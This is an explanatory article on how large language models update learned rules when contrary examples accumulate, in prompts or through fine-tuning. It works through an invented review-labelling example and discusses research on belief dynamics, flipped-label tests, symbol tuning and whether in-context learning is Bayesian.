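# How language models revise learned generalisations when counterexamples accumulate

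## What it means for a language model to revise a generalisation

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The soup was cold and the waiter was", a well-trained model gives "rude" a much higher probability than "triangular". To produce a sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

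These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run the network over a very large amount of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. A regularity that holds across many texts ends up in the weights, without anyone writing a rule about soup or waiters, because an adjustment that captures it improves the predictions for all those texts. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, by training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. In-context learning does not change the weights. A user puts worked examples into the prompt (the text that the model receives before it answers), and the answers change because each prediction depends on all the text before it.

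A generalisation is a regularity that a model applies to cases it has not seen. It can be an exact rule, such as a rule of arithmetic, or a rough tendency, such as "nurses are women". For example, a shop might use a language model to sort customer reviews. The prompt contains a review followed by "Label:", and the shop's software compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The model learned the generalisation that praise is positive in pretraining, so it might give "positive" a probability of 0.88 for the review "Boils in a minute and looks lovely".

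The staff now start giving the model kettle reviews that are full of praise but labelled "negative". Each review is a counterexample, meaning a case that the generalisation covers but that contradicts it. An exception is a counterexample that the model handles separately while keeping the generalisation for other cases. Whether a kettle review is an exception therefore depends on how the model handles it, and can't be determined from the review alone.

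The 0.88 is the model's prior, or how strongly it favours an answer or a rule before it sees the new examples. Wei and colleagues (2023) tested priors against contradictory examples in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. In their flipped-label test, they swapped the labels on the examples in the prompt, marking praise "negative" and complaints "positive", but kept the normal labels in the answer key for the test reviews. On a two-label task, a model therefore scores above 50 percent if it sticks to its prior and below 50 percent if it follows the prompt.

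Researchers often measure how far a prior has moved in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), rather than in probability, mainly because independent pieces of evidence add on this scale. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. For p = 0.88, the ratio is 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3, and its logarithm is about 2. A probability of 0.12 gives about −2. Log-odds also stretch differences near 0 and 1. The step from 0.88 to 0.98 is about as long in log-odds as the step from 0.5 to 0.88, although it is only about a quarter of the size in probability.

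Computing log-odds requires the model's probabilities as well as its answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, read them directly from the values that the network assigns to the answer words "Yes" and "No". The shop should also record probabilities. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.88 to 0.55 to 0.45 and the shop logs only the winning label, it will record "positive", "positive" and "negative", and will report a gradual decline as a sudden reversal.

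### Two routes for contrary evidence

The kettle reviews can reach the model through the prompt or through the weights.

If the staff paste twenty of them above the review they want sorted, the effect lasts only while those twenty stay in the text. The next prompt without them starts again from 0.88. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits how many examples the staff can include.

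If the staff fine-tune the model on the same twenty reviews, the change stays and affects every later prompt. It may well affect reviews of toasters and novels too, since the same weights process every input. To undo it, the shop has to train the model again or restore a saved copy of the old weights.

What a model can infer from information also depends on whether the information comes from the prompt or from fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, the same information each way and tested what it could infer. They used invented people and nonsense words so that pretraining could not help. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For the people tested, the name always came before the description, and the model had to identify the name from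 the description. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect. After plain fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero because it always preferred wrong names that had come after a description in training.

That was the largest gap in their results between putting the data in the prompt and fine-tuning on it. The prompt's advantage was smaller on nonsense comparisons (if femp are more dangerous than glon, are glon less dangerous than femp?). Another dataset took a real-world hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced its nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. For some categories, the training text gave only the parent category, and the prompt hardly helped with inferences about those. Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the team had a model spell out inferences from the data in its prompt and then added them to the training set. In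 many cases, this worked better than putting the data in the prompt.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests the opposite for a different task, learning artificial languages that are each defined by a formal grammar. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the language just taught. The paper used at most 32 examples in the prompt to keep the comparison fair across models. In-context performance varied a lot between models, even within one family, while fine-tuned models of different sizes and makers performed similarly.

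The two findings are compatible. New strings from the same grammar look much like the training strings, whereas a reversed sentence about a celebrity puts the information in an order that the training text never used. Fine-tuning seems to work well on cases close to its training data and less reliably on cases further away, at least without the added inferences. But both projects taught models something new and didn't test whether a model would give up a rule it already had, so their results don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning overturns an old generalisation sooner. They do give good reason to check before applying a result about prompts to fine-tuning, or the reverse.

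### Four outcomes

Suppose the shop goes on adding kettle reviews, by either route. Four things can happen to the generalisation that praise is positive.

- **The rule stays.** The model goes on giving "positive" about 0.88 for praise of any kind, and the odd labels make no visible difference.
- **The rule weakens by degrees.** Each contrary review takes a little off the probability of "positive" for praise in general, and with enough of them "negative" becomes the likelier answer.
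- **The rule gains exceptions.** The model answers "negative" for the kettle reviews and keeps the old rule for the rest.
- **The model drops the rule at once.** For some number of reviews little changes, and then one more, or a few more, reverse the answer for praise of every kind.

When a model meets counterexamples to a rule, it can be right to keep the rule, add an exception or replace the rule. For example, a model that has learned to label a shop's reviews by sentiment might see favourable kettle reviews labelled "negative". If a clerk mislabelled them, the model should keep its rule. If the kettle department uses "negative" to mean "no complaint", the model should add an exception for kettles. If the shop has swapped its two labels throughout, the model should replace the rule as soon as possible. The first few counterexamples look the same in all three situations, so a model that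 receives only reviews and labels has to decide from its prior and from how the cases accumulate.

Social psychologists named three of these patterns when they studied how people's stereotypes respond to individuals who do not fit. Weber and Crocker (1983) compared the three accounts. In bookkeeping, every relevant piece of information adjusts the stereotype a little. In conversion, dramatic or salient cases change it radically. In subtyping, people form a new category for those who do not fit. Gershman and Cikara explain in *Structure learning principles of stereotype change* that subtyping protects the group's stereotype by setting deviant individuals apart from the group.

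Bookkeeping thus corresponds to a rule that weakens gradually, subtyping to one that gains exceptions, and conversion to one that is dropped all at once. Conversion fits only loosely, because psychologists use the term for a change caused by a striking case, whereas a model's answers may flip after a long run of ordinary reviews. Abrupt change can also happen without any new cases, as in grokking, where a model's accuracy on unseen cases jumps long after it has fitted its training cases. For language models, it is safest to use "conversion" to mean only that the change is abrupt, whatever its cause.

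### Why one test is not enough

The hardest outcome to interpret is the one where the rule stays. *A Rational Approach to Stereotype Change* (Spicer and Sanborn, 2017) gives three reasons a stereotype can survive contrary evidence. People may have taken the evidence into account, but it was too weak to outweigh their prior belief. The cases may not have been striking enough to trigger a conversion. Or people may have treated the cases as a subtype and excluded them when judging the group.

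In the shop example, suppose the model still labels praise for novels "positive" after twenty contrary kettle reviews. All three readings are possible. The model's log-odds may have slipped from 2.0 to 1.9, which is too little to change the label, it may be one review short of a reversal, or it may already have learned the kettle reviews as exceptions. We can't tell which from its labels for novels alone.

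A better test measures the probability the model assigns to "positive" on three sets of favourable reviews: the counterexamples, similar reviews it has not seen (new praise for kettles), and ordinary reviews (praise for other products). The table shows the pattern expected under each outcome. The figures are invented, and every cell would have been 0.88 before the first counterexample.

| Outcome after twenty contrary reviews | The twenty contrary reviews | New praise for kettles | Praise for other products |
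|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stays | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Rule weakens by degrees (caught partway) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rule gains exceptions, one review at a time | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Rule gains an exception for kettles as a group | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Model drops the rule at once | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Exceptions take up two rows because a model can make them in two ways. It can memorise the answer to each review without learning a rule that applies to new ones, or it can learn a narrower rule, "praise for kettles is negative", as an exception to the old one. The narrower rule is closer to the psychologists' subtype because it covers kettle reviews that the model has never seen.

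The staff need every column. Without results on the twenty contrary reviews, they can't tell whether a model has memorised those reviews or learned nothing. Without results on the new kettle reviews, they can't tell memorisation from the narrower rule. Without results on other products, they can't tell an exception for kettles from the loss of the whole generalisation.

Lampinen and colleagues built their hierarchy test on a similar principle, although they were not studying counterexamples. One set of questions rephrased the trained facts to confirm that the model had learned them, and separate sets covered reversals, deductions and the sparsely described categories. The rephrased questions alone would have shown very little about what the model could do with the facts.

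When the contrary cases are given in the prompt, the labelled kettle reviews are still there when the model answers. If one of them is also the test question, the model can simply copy the label, so a figure of 0.12 in the first column is weak evidence without the other two columns. After fine-tuning, the reviews are no longer in the prompt, so the same figure shows at least that the weights have changed.

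The test sets should also include some hostile reviews. A model that has begun to answer "negative" to everything and a model that has properly swapped the two labels both produce the bottom row of the table, but only the second calls a hostile review "positive". A single accuracy score can also hide what a model is doing. In a flipped-label test with equal numbers of favourable and hostile reviews, a model that always answers "negative" scores 50 percent, the same as one that guesses.

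Even three well-chosen sets show the rule's state at only one point. A rule that weakens gradually will also reach 0.12 in every column if the counterexamples keep coming, and its row will then match that of a rule dropped at once. To tell gradual from sudden change, the shop has to repeat the measurement after one contrary review, then after two, five, ten and so on. It should examine the results in log-odds as well as probability, because a steady fall in log-odds from 4 to −4 appears in probability as a long flat stretch, a steep fall and another flat stretch.

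Averaging can have the opposite effect and make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose that half the shop's prompts have already flipped the model to 0.12 and the other half have left it at 0.88. The mean is 0.50, which the table gives for a rule partway through a gradual decline, although no single prompt produced anything near it. Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences of examples for each condition and fitted their equations to the averages. They acknowledge that the equations describe such averages better than they describe the raw data. A smooth curve from an experiment like that is good evidence about the average over many prompts, but researchers need the individual runs to tell whether the model changed smoothly within any one prompt.

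## How contrary examples in the prompt add up

Suppose the staff add favourable kettle reviews labelled "negative" to the prompt one at a time, and after each one they record the probability the model gives to "negative" for a new favourable review. In work first posted in November 2025 and revised in March 2026, Bigelow and colleagues derived an equation for how this probability should change as the examples accumulate. The equation is Bayes' rule with one correction, and it also gives the transition point, the number of contrary examples at which the old and new behaviour are equally likely.

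### From Bayes' rule to a curve

Call "praise is positive" the old rule and "praise is negative" the new rule. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of the new rule after the examples are its odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio: how probable the labels are if the new rule holds, divided by how probable they are if the old rule holds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition:

log-odds of the new rule = prior log-odds + evidence

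The prior log-odds, b, are negative when the model initially favours the old rule. In the kettle shop example, the model initially assigns a probability of 0.12 to the label "negative" for a favourable review, so b is about −2.

To calculate the evidence, Bigelow and colleagues borrowed an assumption from research on how people learn rules, that the log-probability of the examples under a rule falls in proportion to the number of labels that contradict it. In their prompts, every label fits the new rule and contradicts the old one. On this assumption alone, the evidence for the new rule over the old one would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples, and the hundredth example would count as much as the first.

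Earlier measurements on language models don't fit that. As a prompt gets longer, the model predicts each next example better, but the improvement slows. The model's surprise at the nth example (its negative log-probability) falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as A/n^α, where A is a constant. Adding up those parts from the first example to the Nth gives approximately A/(1−α) times N^(1−α). The team used this total in place of N and wrote γ for A/(1−α), which gives the full equation:

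log-odds of the new rule = b + γN^(1−α)

- b is the prior log-odds of the new rule.
- N is the number of contrary examples in the prompt.
- γ (gamma) sets the strength of the evidence. At N = 1 the evidence is exactly γ.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later examples lose weight. At α = 0 they all count equally. At α = 0.5 the evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples.

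The discount describes what models do but doesn't explain it. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, use the same form and attribute the discount to correlated observations. That is plausible for the shop, since the tenth kettle review looks a lot like the first nine, but neither team tested it.

To get a probability from the log-odds, compute 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). The model assumes that the probability of the new answer equals the probability of the new rule. (An intermediate equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with the final model.) At the transition point the log-odds are zero, and solving for N gives

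N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

### A worked example

With the invented values b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −6 plus the square root of N.

| Contrary examples | Evidence | Log-odds of the new behaviour | Probability of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.98 |

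Each contrary example adds less to the log-odds than the one before. The first adds 1, and the 36th adds about 0.08. The evidence builds gradually, but someone who recorded only the winning answer at 4, 16 and 64 examples would see only a sudden reversal.

How sudden the change looks also depends on the axis. Researchers often plot prompt length on a logarithmic scale, where the probability rises steeply from 0.04 at 8 examples to 0.12 at 16, 0.42 at 32 and 0.88 at 64. On a linear scale the curve is much gentler. Even where it is steepest, each extra example adds only about two percentage points.

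Changing b from −6 to −3 lowers N* from 36 to 9 and raises the starting probability from 0.002 to 0.047. N* depends on b and γ only through their ratio, so a late transition can mean either a strong prior or weak evidence. The transition point alone therefore doesn't show how firmly a model holds its rule.

N* is even more sensitive to α. With b = −6 and γ = 1, N* rises from 6 at α = 0 to 1,296 at α = 0.75. A small error in α could therefore badly distort a forecast for a long prompt.

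### How well the equation fits real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Their main prompts repeated the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" with different statements, each followed by the answer a particular persona would give, such as one who believes that life has no meaning. The answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always agreeing. The team chose personas whose answers the model rarely gives without examples but gives almost every time after 128 examples or fewer.

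They also varied the prior directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations while it processes the prompt. In their model, steering with strength m adds a·m to the log-odds, where a is a constant. Steering therefore works like a change in b and moves the transition point without changing the examples.

The team fitted a, b, γ and α to average probabilities at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They left out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted their results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five persona datasets, and the correlation for the transition points was 0.97.

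The 0.98 correlation was measured on held-out data with new steering strengths, but the fit had already used every prompt length at other strengths. It is therefore good evidence that changing the prior shifts the curve as the equation predicts, but much weaker evidence that a fit to the first 30 examples could forecast the effect of the 100th. A high correlation is also easier to get when most of the curves climb from near 0 to near 1.

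The fit was also close for other models. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, two models of similar size. It was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples. The correlation dropped to 0.87 for traits that the model already favours, such as an interest in science.

The test closest to the kettle shop used flipped labels. The prompt contained sentences about finance, and the team rotated the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" so that each took another's meaning. The correlation was 0.96, and the model needed substantially more examples than in the persona tests. Flipped-label results also vary with model size.

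The evidence for the equation is narrower than it appears from these numbers. The equation allows for only two competing rules and describes averages better than individual prompts, and the team used only prompts in which every example supported the new behaviour. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Abrupt change within one prompt

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, followed individual sequences instead of averages. They gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a list of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced it. While the list was short, the model put a high probability on "random". Past a certain length, it moved rapidly to high confidence in "non-random". The team found this shift for nine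 patterns, at a different length for each.

Bayesian arithmetic gives a similar curve. A fair coin produces any particular list of N flips with probability 1/2^N, while a known repeating pattern produces its list with probability 1. Each flip that fits the pattern therefore adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the pattern's log-odds. If the prior log-odds are −6, the pattern becomes the likelier explanation at the ninth flip, and its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 in about six flips. So a model can change its answer quickly within one prompt even when each flip adds the same amount of evidence.

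The 2023 paper argues that the sharp curves favour Bayesian model selection over Bayesian model averaging. In averaging, a learner weights the predictions of all its hypotheses by their probabilities, which the paper says would produce gradual change. In selection, it uses only the most probable hypothesis. But the later belief-dynamics model averages over two hypotheses and also produces S-shaped curves, which are steep whenever each example carries a lot of evidence. Strict selection would make the answer jump at a single flip, so a steep curve alone doesn't show which method a model is using.

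### When only some of the examples are contrary

Real prompts usually mix contrary cases with ordinary ones. Bigelow and colleagues did not test such mixtures, so what follows is an inference from their likelihood assumption.

Suppose a share q of the N examples is contrary. The old rule gets those wrong, which makes qN errors. The new rule gets the ordinary examples wrong, which makes (1−q)N errors. The net evidence for the new rule is proportional to the difference, (2q−1)N. With the same discount as before,

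log-odds of the new rule = b + γ(2q−1)N^(1−α)

In the worked example, N* is 36 when all the examples are contrary, 144 when three quarters are, and 900 when 60 percent are. At exactly half, the two kinds of example cancel and the log-odds stay at −6 however long the prompt is. When fewer than half are contrary, lengthening the prompt in the same proportions strengthens the old rule, so a minority of counterexamples never flips it.

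Suppose the prompt contains 60 ordinary favourable reviews labelled "positive" and 20 favourable kettle reviews labelled "negative". The old rule makes 20 errors and the fully reversed rule makes 60, so a learner that can choose only between these rules keeps the old one and treats the kettle labels as noise. This is the right outcome if those labels are mistakes, but not if kettles are a genuine exception.

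To handle the kettles, the learner needs a third hypothesis, "praise is positive, except for kettles". It makes no errors on these 80 reviews, so if the pattern continues it will eventually become the most probable hypothesis, however low its prior. If the clerk had instead scattered the 20 contrary labels evenly, 5 would fall on kettles and 15 on other products. The exception rule would then get 15 ordinary kettle reviews and 15 contrary reviews of other products wrong, for 30 errors against the old rule's 20. An exception differs from noise because its contrary cases have something in common, which a count of counterexamples leaves out.

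The exception can still take many reviews to learn. If kettles stay at a quarter of the reviews and the exception rule also starts at −6 relative to the old rule, it catches up only after 576 reviews, 144 of them for kettles. This figure is a rough estimate, because the discount was not fitted on mixed prompts.

There is some evidence that a model can keep two patterns apart. Kowalyshyn and colleagues arranged 16 nouns either in a four-by-four grid or in a ring, and gave Llama-3.1-8B long random walks in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. They then interleaved stretches from the two layouts. In a version where both layouts used the same 16 words and each supplied half the prompt, both layouts were visible in the network's activations, in separate directions. If the conflicting evidence had cancelled out, neither layout should have emerged. Handling an exception takes more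 than storing two patterns, however, because the model must also apply each one in the right cases.

### Recent examples can outweigh older ones

The formula for mixed prompts does not account for order, so twenty contrary reviews count the same whether the staff scatter them through the prompt or put them all at the end. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that order matters a great deal, at least for numbers.

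In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B received a thousand numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then changed to 700 without warning. The model's predictions quickly centred on 700, but their spread first widened, reflecting high uncertainty, then took about 300 tokens to return to the true value.

The team compared this with an ideal Bayesian observer that assumes the source never changes and so in effect averages everything it has seen. Its expected mean would be only about 336 after 100 new numbers and 500 after a thousand. Llama adjusted much faster. At 100 new numbers, the contrary cases made up 9 percent of the prompt, and under the mixed-evidence formula the other 91 percent would heavily outweigh them.

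So the claim that a minority never flips the rule holds only for a model that weighs all its examples equally. A minority that arrives together at the end may well flip it. A Bayesian observer that allowed for a changing source would also discount old numbers after a clear break, so this doesn't make the model irrational. When the team alternated the two sources over ten blocks of a thousand numbers, the model adapted faster at later switches, which suggests that it had learned from the prompt that the source can switch. But the experiment used numerical sequences and a very small model, so a run of kettle reviews may not work as quickly.

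### When disconfirming evidence counts for less

A single γ also assumes that every contrary example carries equal weight. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) found large differences in weight when Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, chose repeatedly between two slot machines, with the payouts so far listed in the prompt.

The model's choices were described with a standard equation from psychology, in which the learner keeps an estimate of what each machine pays. After each payout, the learner moves the estimate toward the payout by a fraction of the gap between them, called the learning rate. The fitted rate was 0.87 for payouts above the estimate and 0.10 for payouts below it. If the estimate is 25 cents, a payout of 50 cents raises it to about 47 cents, while a payout of zero lowers it only to 22.5 cents.

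This apparent optimism depended on who had made the choice. When the prompt also revealed what the unchosen machine would have paid, bad results from that machine counted for more than good ones. An equation with two rates, a higher one for results that supported the model's choice and a lower one for results that went against it, fitted better than an equation with four. When the prompt attributed the play to someone else, good and bad results counted equally.

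The kettle reviews resemble the last case because the labels come from the shop, not the model. If the model had labelled the reviews itself and a user kept correcting it, the conversation would be closer to the first case, and it might take more corrections to produce the same change. This is a guess based on gambling tasks given to one old model. The learning rates come from fitting an equation to the model's choices, and Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could produce the same choices. They also found the same asymmetries in small networks trained from scratch on the slot-machine tasks, so weighting outcomes unevenly may be a good way to earn rewards in that setting.

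### Is any of this really Bayesian?

In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that a perfectly pretrained model would perform Bayesian model averaging over the examples in its prompt. Actual models are not perfectly pretrained, so whether they behave this way needs testing.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. It uses data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. A Bayesian who knows that order is irrelevant can't learn anything from data she has made up herself. Suppose a model has seen 50 flips and gives heads a probability of 0.3. It then generates 25 more flips, which are added to the prompt, and predicts again. A single continuation may move the prediction up or down, but if the model is Bayesian,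 the average over many continuations must remain 0.3. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Falck and colleagues ran the test on models from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4. With 50 real flips and 25 generated ones, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, failures became more frequent. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

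That verdict is less damaging for long continuations than it sounds. A model with a 1 percent chance of going astray at each generated item has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once in a hundred items. Falck and colleagues make this point and kept the continuations short because of it. The failures on short continuations are harder to excuse. The test also measures drift on invented data, so it doesn't directly show how a model responds to real counterexamples.

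A second check compared how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin shrank as flips accumulated with the known rate for a Bayesian. It shrank too slowly in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and came closer to the right rate in Mistral-7B and the largest GPT-3. The discount in the belief-dynamics model may reflect something similar. A Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would have α = 0, so a positive α is a departure from the simplest Bayesian account.

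*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization*, a 2025 reply to the martingale critique, accepts that language models systematically violate the martingale property but argues that they still achieve optimal performance in information-theoretic terms. If its title is right, Bayesian equations should fit averages over many prompts better than individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues report this pattern for their own equations.

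A rival explanation involves copying rather than beliefs. Some components of a network, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues cite Arditi's argument that such copying fully explains how Llama learns to predict neighbours in random walks, and they test this claim with the grid and the ring.

Their fitted prior was lower for the grid, which takes more information to describe than the ring (96 bits against 64). They interpreted this as a bias towards simpler structures, and argued that copying would not produce such a bias. Two layouts are too few to show that, since the grid and the ring also differ in how many neighbours each word has.

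Their interventions are more informative. They took the network's activations at the last word of a grid prompt and inserted them into a run on a ring prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this shifted the predictions almost entirely to grid neighbours, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt. So the inserted activations control the answer. But a grid prompt of that length would very likely have contained those pairs, so the activations could reflect copying during the grid run. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about structure probably work side by side, which seems the safest reading for now.

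For the kettle shop, copying should mainly affect reviews that resemble the ones in the prompt, whereas a change of belief about the labels should also affect reviews of novels and toasters. The belief-dynamics equation can fit either curve, so a good fit doesn't show which mechanism is responsible.

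## Examples that reverse the usual meaning of labels

According to the belief-dynamics equation, enough contrary examples will overturn any prior, because the evidence keeps growing, however slowly. Flipped-label tests show how far real models move away from their priors.

A short prompt for such a test might contain these four reviews:

| Review | Usual label | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
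| Boils in a minute and looks lovely | positive | negative |
| Leaked all over the counter | negative | positive |
| Best kettle I have owned | positive | negative |
| Stopped working after a week | negative | positive |

The prompt then gives a fifth review, "Quiet, quick and easy to clean", and leaves its label blank. A model will answer "positive" if it sticks to its prior and "negative" if it follows the examples.

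Suppose a model can tell praise from complaints 90 percent of the time, and the test set contains equal numbers of each. Its score depends on how it uses the examples and which answer key the researchers choose.

| What the model does | Score on the usual labels | Score on the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its prior | 90% | 10% |
| Guesses, or always gives the same answer | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the reversed labels | 10% | 90% |

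A model that scores 10 percent on the usual labels has to recognise which reviews are praise and then give the opposite label. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, since a model that guesses on 100 reviews scores below 40 percent only about 2 percent of the time. A model that follows the reversed examples perfectly still scores above zero because it misreads some reviews. Its score is 100 percent minus its score with normal labels.

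### The 2023 result on model size

Wei, Lu and colleagues put 32 examples in each prompt, 16 per label, and raised the share of reversed labels from none to all. They used six two-label tasks, including classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and scored the answers against the usual labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 percent with normal labels to 22.5 percent with every label reversed. Reversing all its answers would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7 percent, so the actual drop was about 84 percent of the drop from a complete reversal. The accuracy of small models barely changed and often stayed above 50 percent.

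The team concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. This was surprising because larger models presumably have stronger priors to overcome. But the team's definition of "large" weakens the conclusion. The accuracy of the biggest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion weights, fell only to 50 percent when every label was reversed, and the team classed it as small because it behaved like the small models. OpenAI had not published the sizes of several other models in the comparison.

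The largest version of GPT-3 scored no better than guessing on two of the six tasks, even with normal labels. A model that can't tell the two classes apart will score near 50 percent whatever labels the prompt uses. Larger models may therefore seem better at overriding their priors partly because they are better at the tasks themselves.

Google's PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because all three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) were trained on the same data. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent when all the labels were reversed. The task also mattered, as even the small models moved towards the reversed labels when separating subjective from objective sentences. Wei, Lu and colleagues could not explain this, but a weak prior about those two labels would produce it.

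### Partial and complete reversal

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed both parts of that conclusion. They tested Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and added examples until the context window was full. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reversed label, so a model that followed the prompt would score above 50 percent. Both small and large models moved towards the reversed labels and did better than guessing, but they remained less certain than with normal labels.

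Kossen and colleagues measured certainty with entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The maximum is 0.69 for two labels and 1.39 for four, assuming natural logarithms. At the longest prompts, Llama-2-70B's entropy was higher with reversed labels than with normal ones, by 0.17 on film-review sentiment and by 1.00 on a news task with four topics. These gaps had stopped shrinking, so the researchers concluded that pretraining has an effect that examples in the prompt can't overcome.

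For large models, the two teams mostly disagree about what counts as overriding the labels' usual meaning. Wei, Lu and colleagues asked whether the examples pushed accuracy below 50 percent. Kossen and colleagues asked whether the model treated the new labels like the old ones. A model that goes 84 percent of the way towards adopting the new labels passes the first test but may well fail the second.

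The results for small models differ, but Kossen and colleagues used newer models and often longer prompts, and either could explain the difference. Both projects found a fairly small gap in certainty for subjective and objective sentences. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was 0.01, compared with 0.52 for film reviews.

The evidence does not establish the claim of permanence. Any learner that starts by favouring the old labels will be less certain of the new ones after the same number of examples. Flattening curves are better evidence, but the discount in the belief-dynamics equation also produces them. In the earlier worked example, the first hundred examples add 10 to the log-odds and the next hundred add about 4, so the curve flattens without ever reaching a ceiling. These models' context windows were too short to distinguish a ceiling from very slow progress.

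Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the labels matters. They gave the models equal numbers of normal and reversed labels, with the normal labels first, the reversed labels first, or the two alternating. The models favoured whichever labels came last, whereas all three prompts would have led to the same predictions if every example counted equally. Recency therefore affects predictions for labelled text as well as for the number sequences in the previous section.

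### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it does what a user asks. It made PaLM worse at following reversed labels. The instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, matched the usual labels at least 50 percent of the time, even when every example's label was reversed.

The instruction-tuned models could still learn from examples. When Wei, Lu and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 percentage points. In the belief-dynamics equation, instruction tuning seems to have increased the strength of the evidence, but increased the prior against it more. Nobody fitted the equation to these models, so this is only an interpretation.

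Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to restore the lost ability. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts built from 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters, so the model could work out what a label meant only from the examples. None of the fine-tuning prompts contained reversed labels.

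The team then tested the models on new two-label tasks, with four examples per label, and scored them on the reversed labels. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below 50 percent. Symbol tuning raised average accuracy by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-weight model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion. The symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM models, which had no instruction tuning.

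Even so, the average was not significantly better than guessing. After symbol tuning, the models no longer defaulted to the usual labels, but they clearly followed the reversed ones on only some datasets. The prompts held eight examples, a quarter of the number in the earlier flipped-label test, so some models may have been close to their transition point. Symbol tuning also reduced the smallest model's accuracy on prompts with ordinary labels and instructions, from 63.9 to 57.6 percent.

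Fine-tuning after pretraining can raise or lower the number of counterexamples a model needs to revise a learned rule, even when the fine-tuning data is unrelated to that rule. The model's size and pretraining therefore don't fix this number.

### A measure that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight small open-weight models (1 to 12 billion parameters) on eight tasks, using up to eight examples per prompt. His main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task, from which he concludes that small models cannot flip their labels.

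The rate has to be zero, even for a model that follows the reversed labels perfectly, because the rate counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the reversed label. For a favourable review, the true label is "positive" and the reversed label is "negative", and one answer can't be both. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the prompts rotate the labels so that each takes another's meaning.

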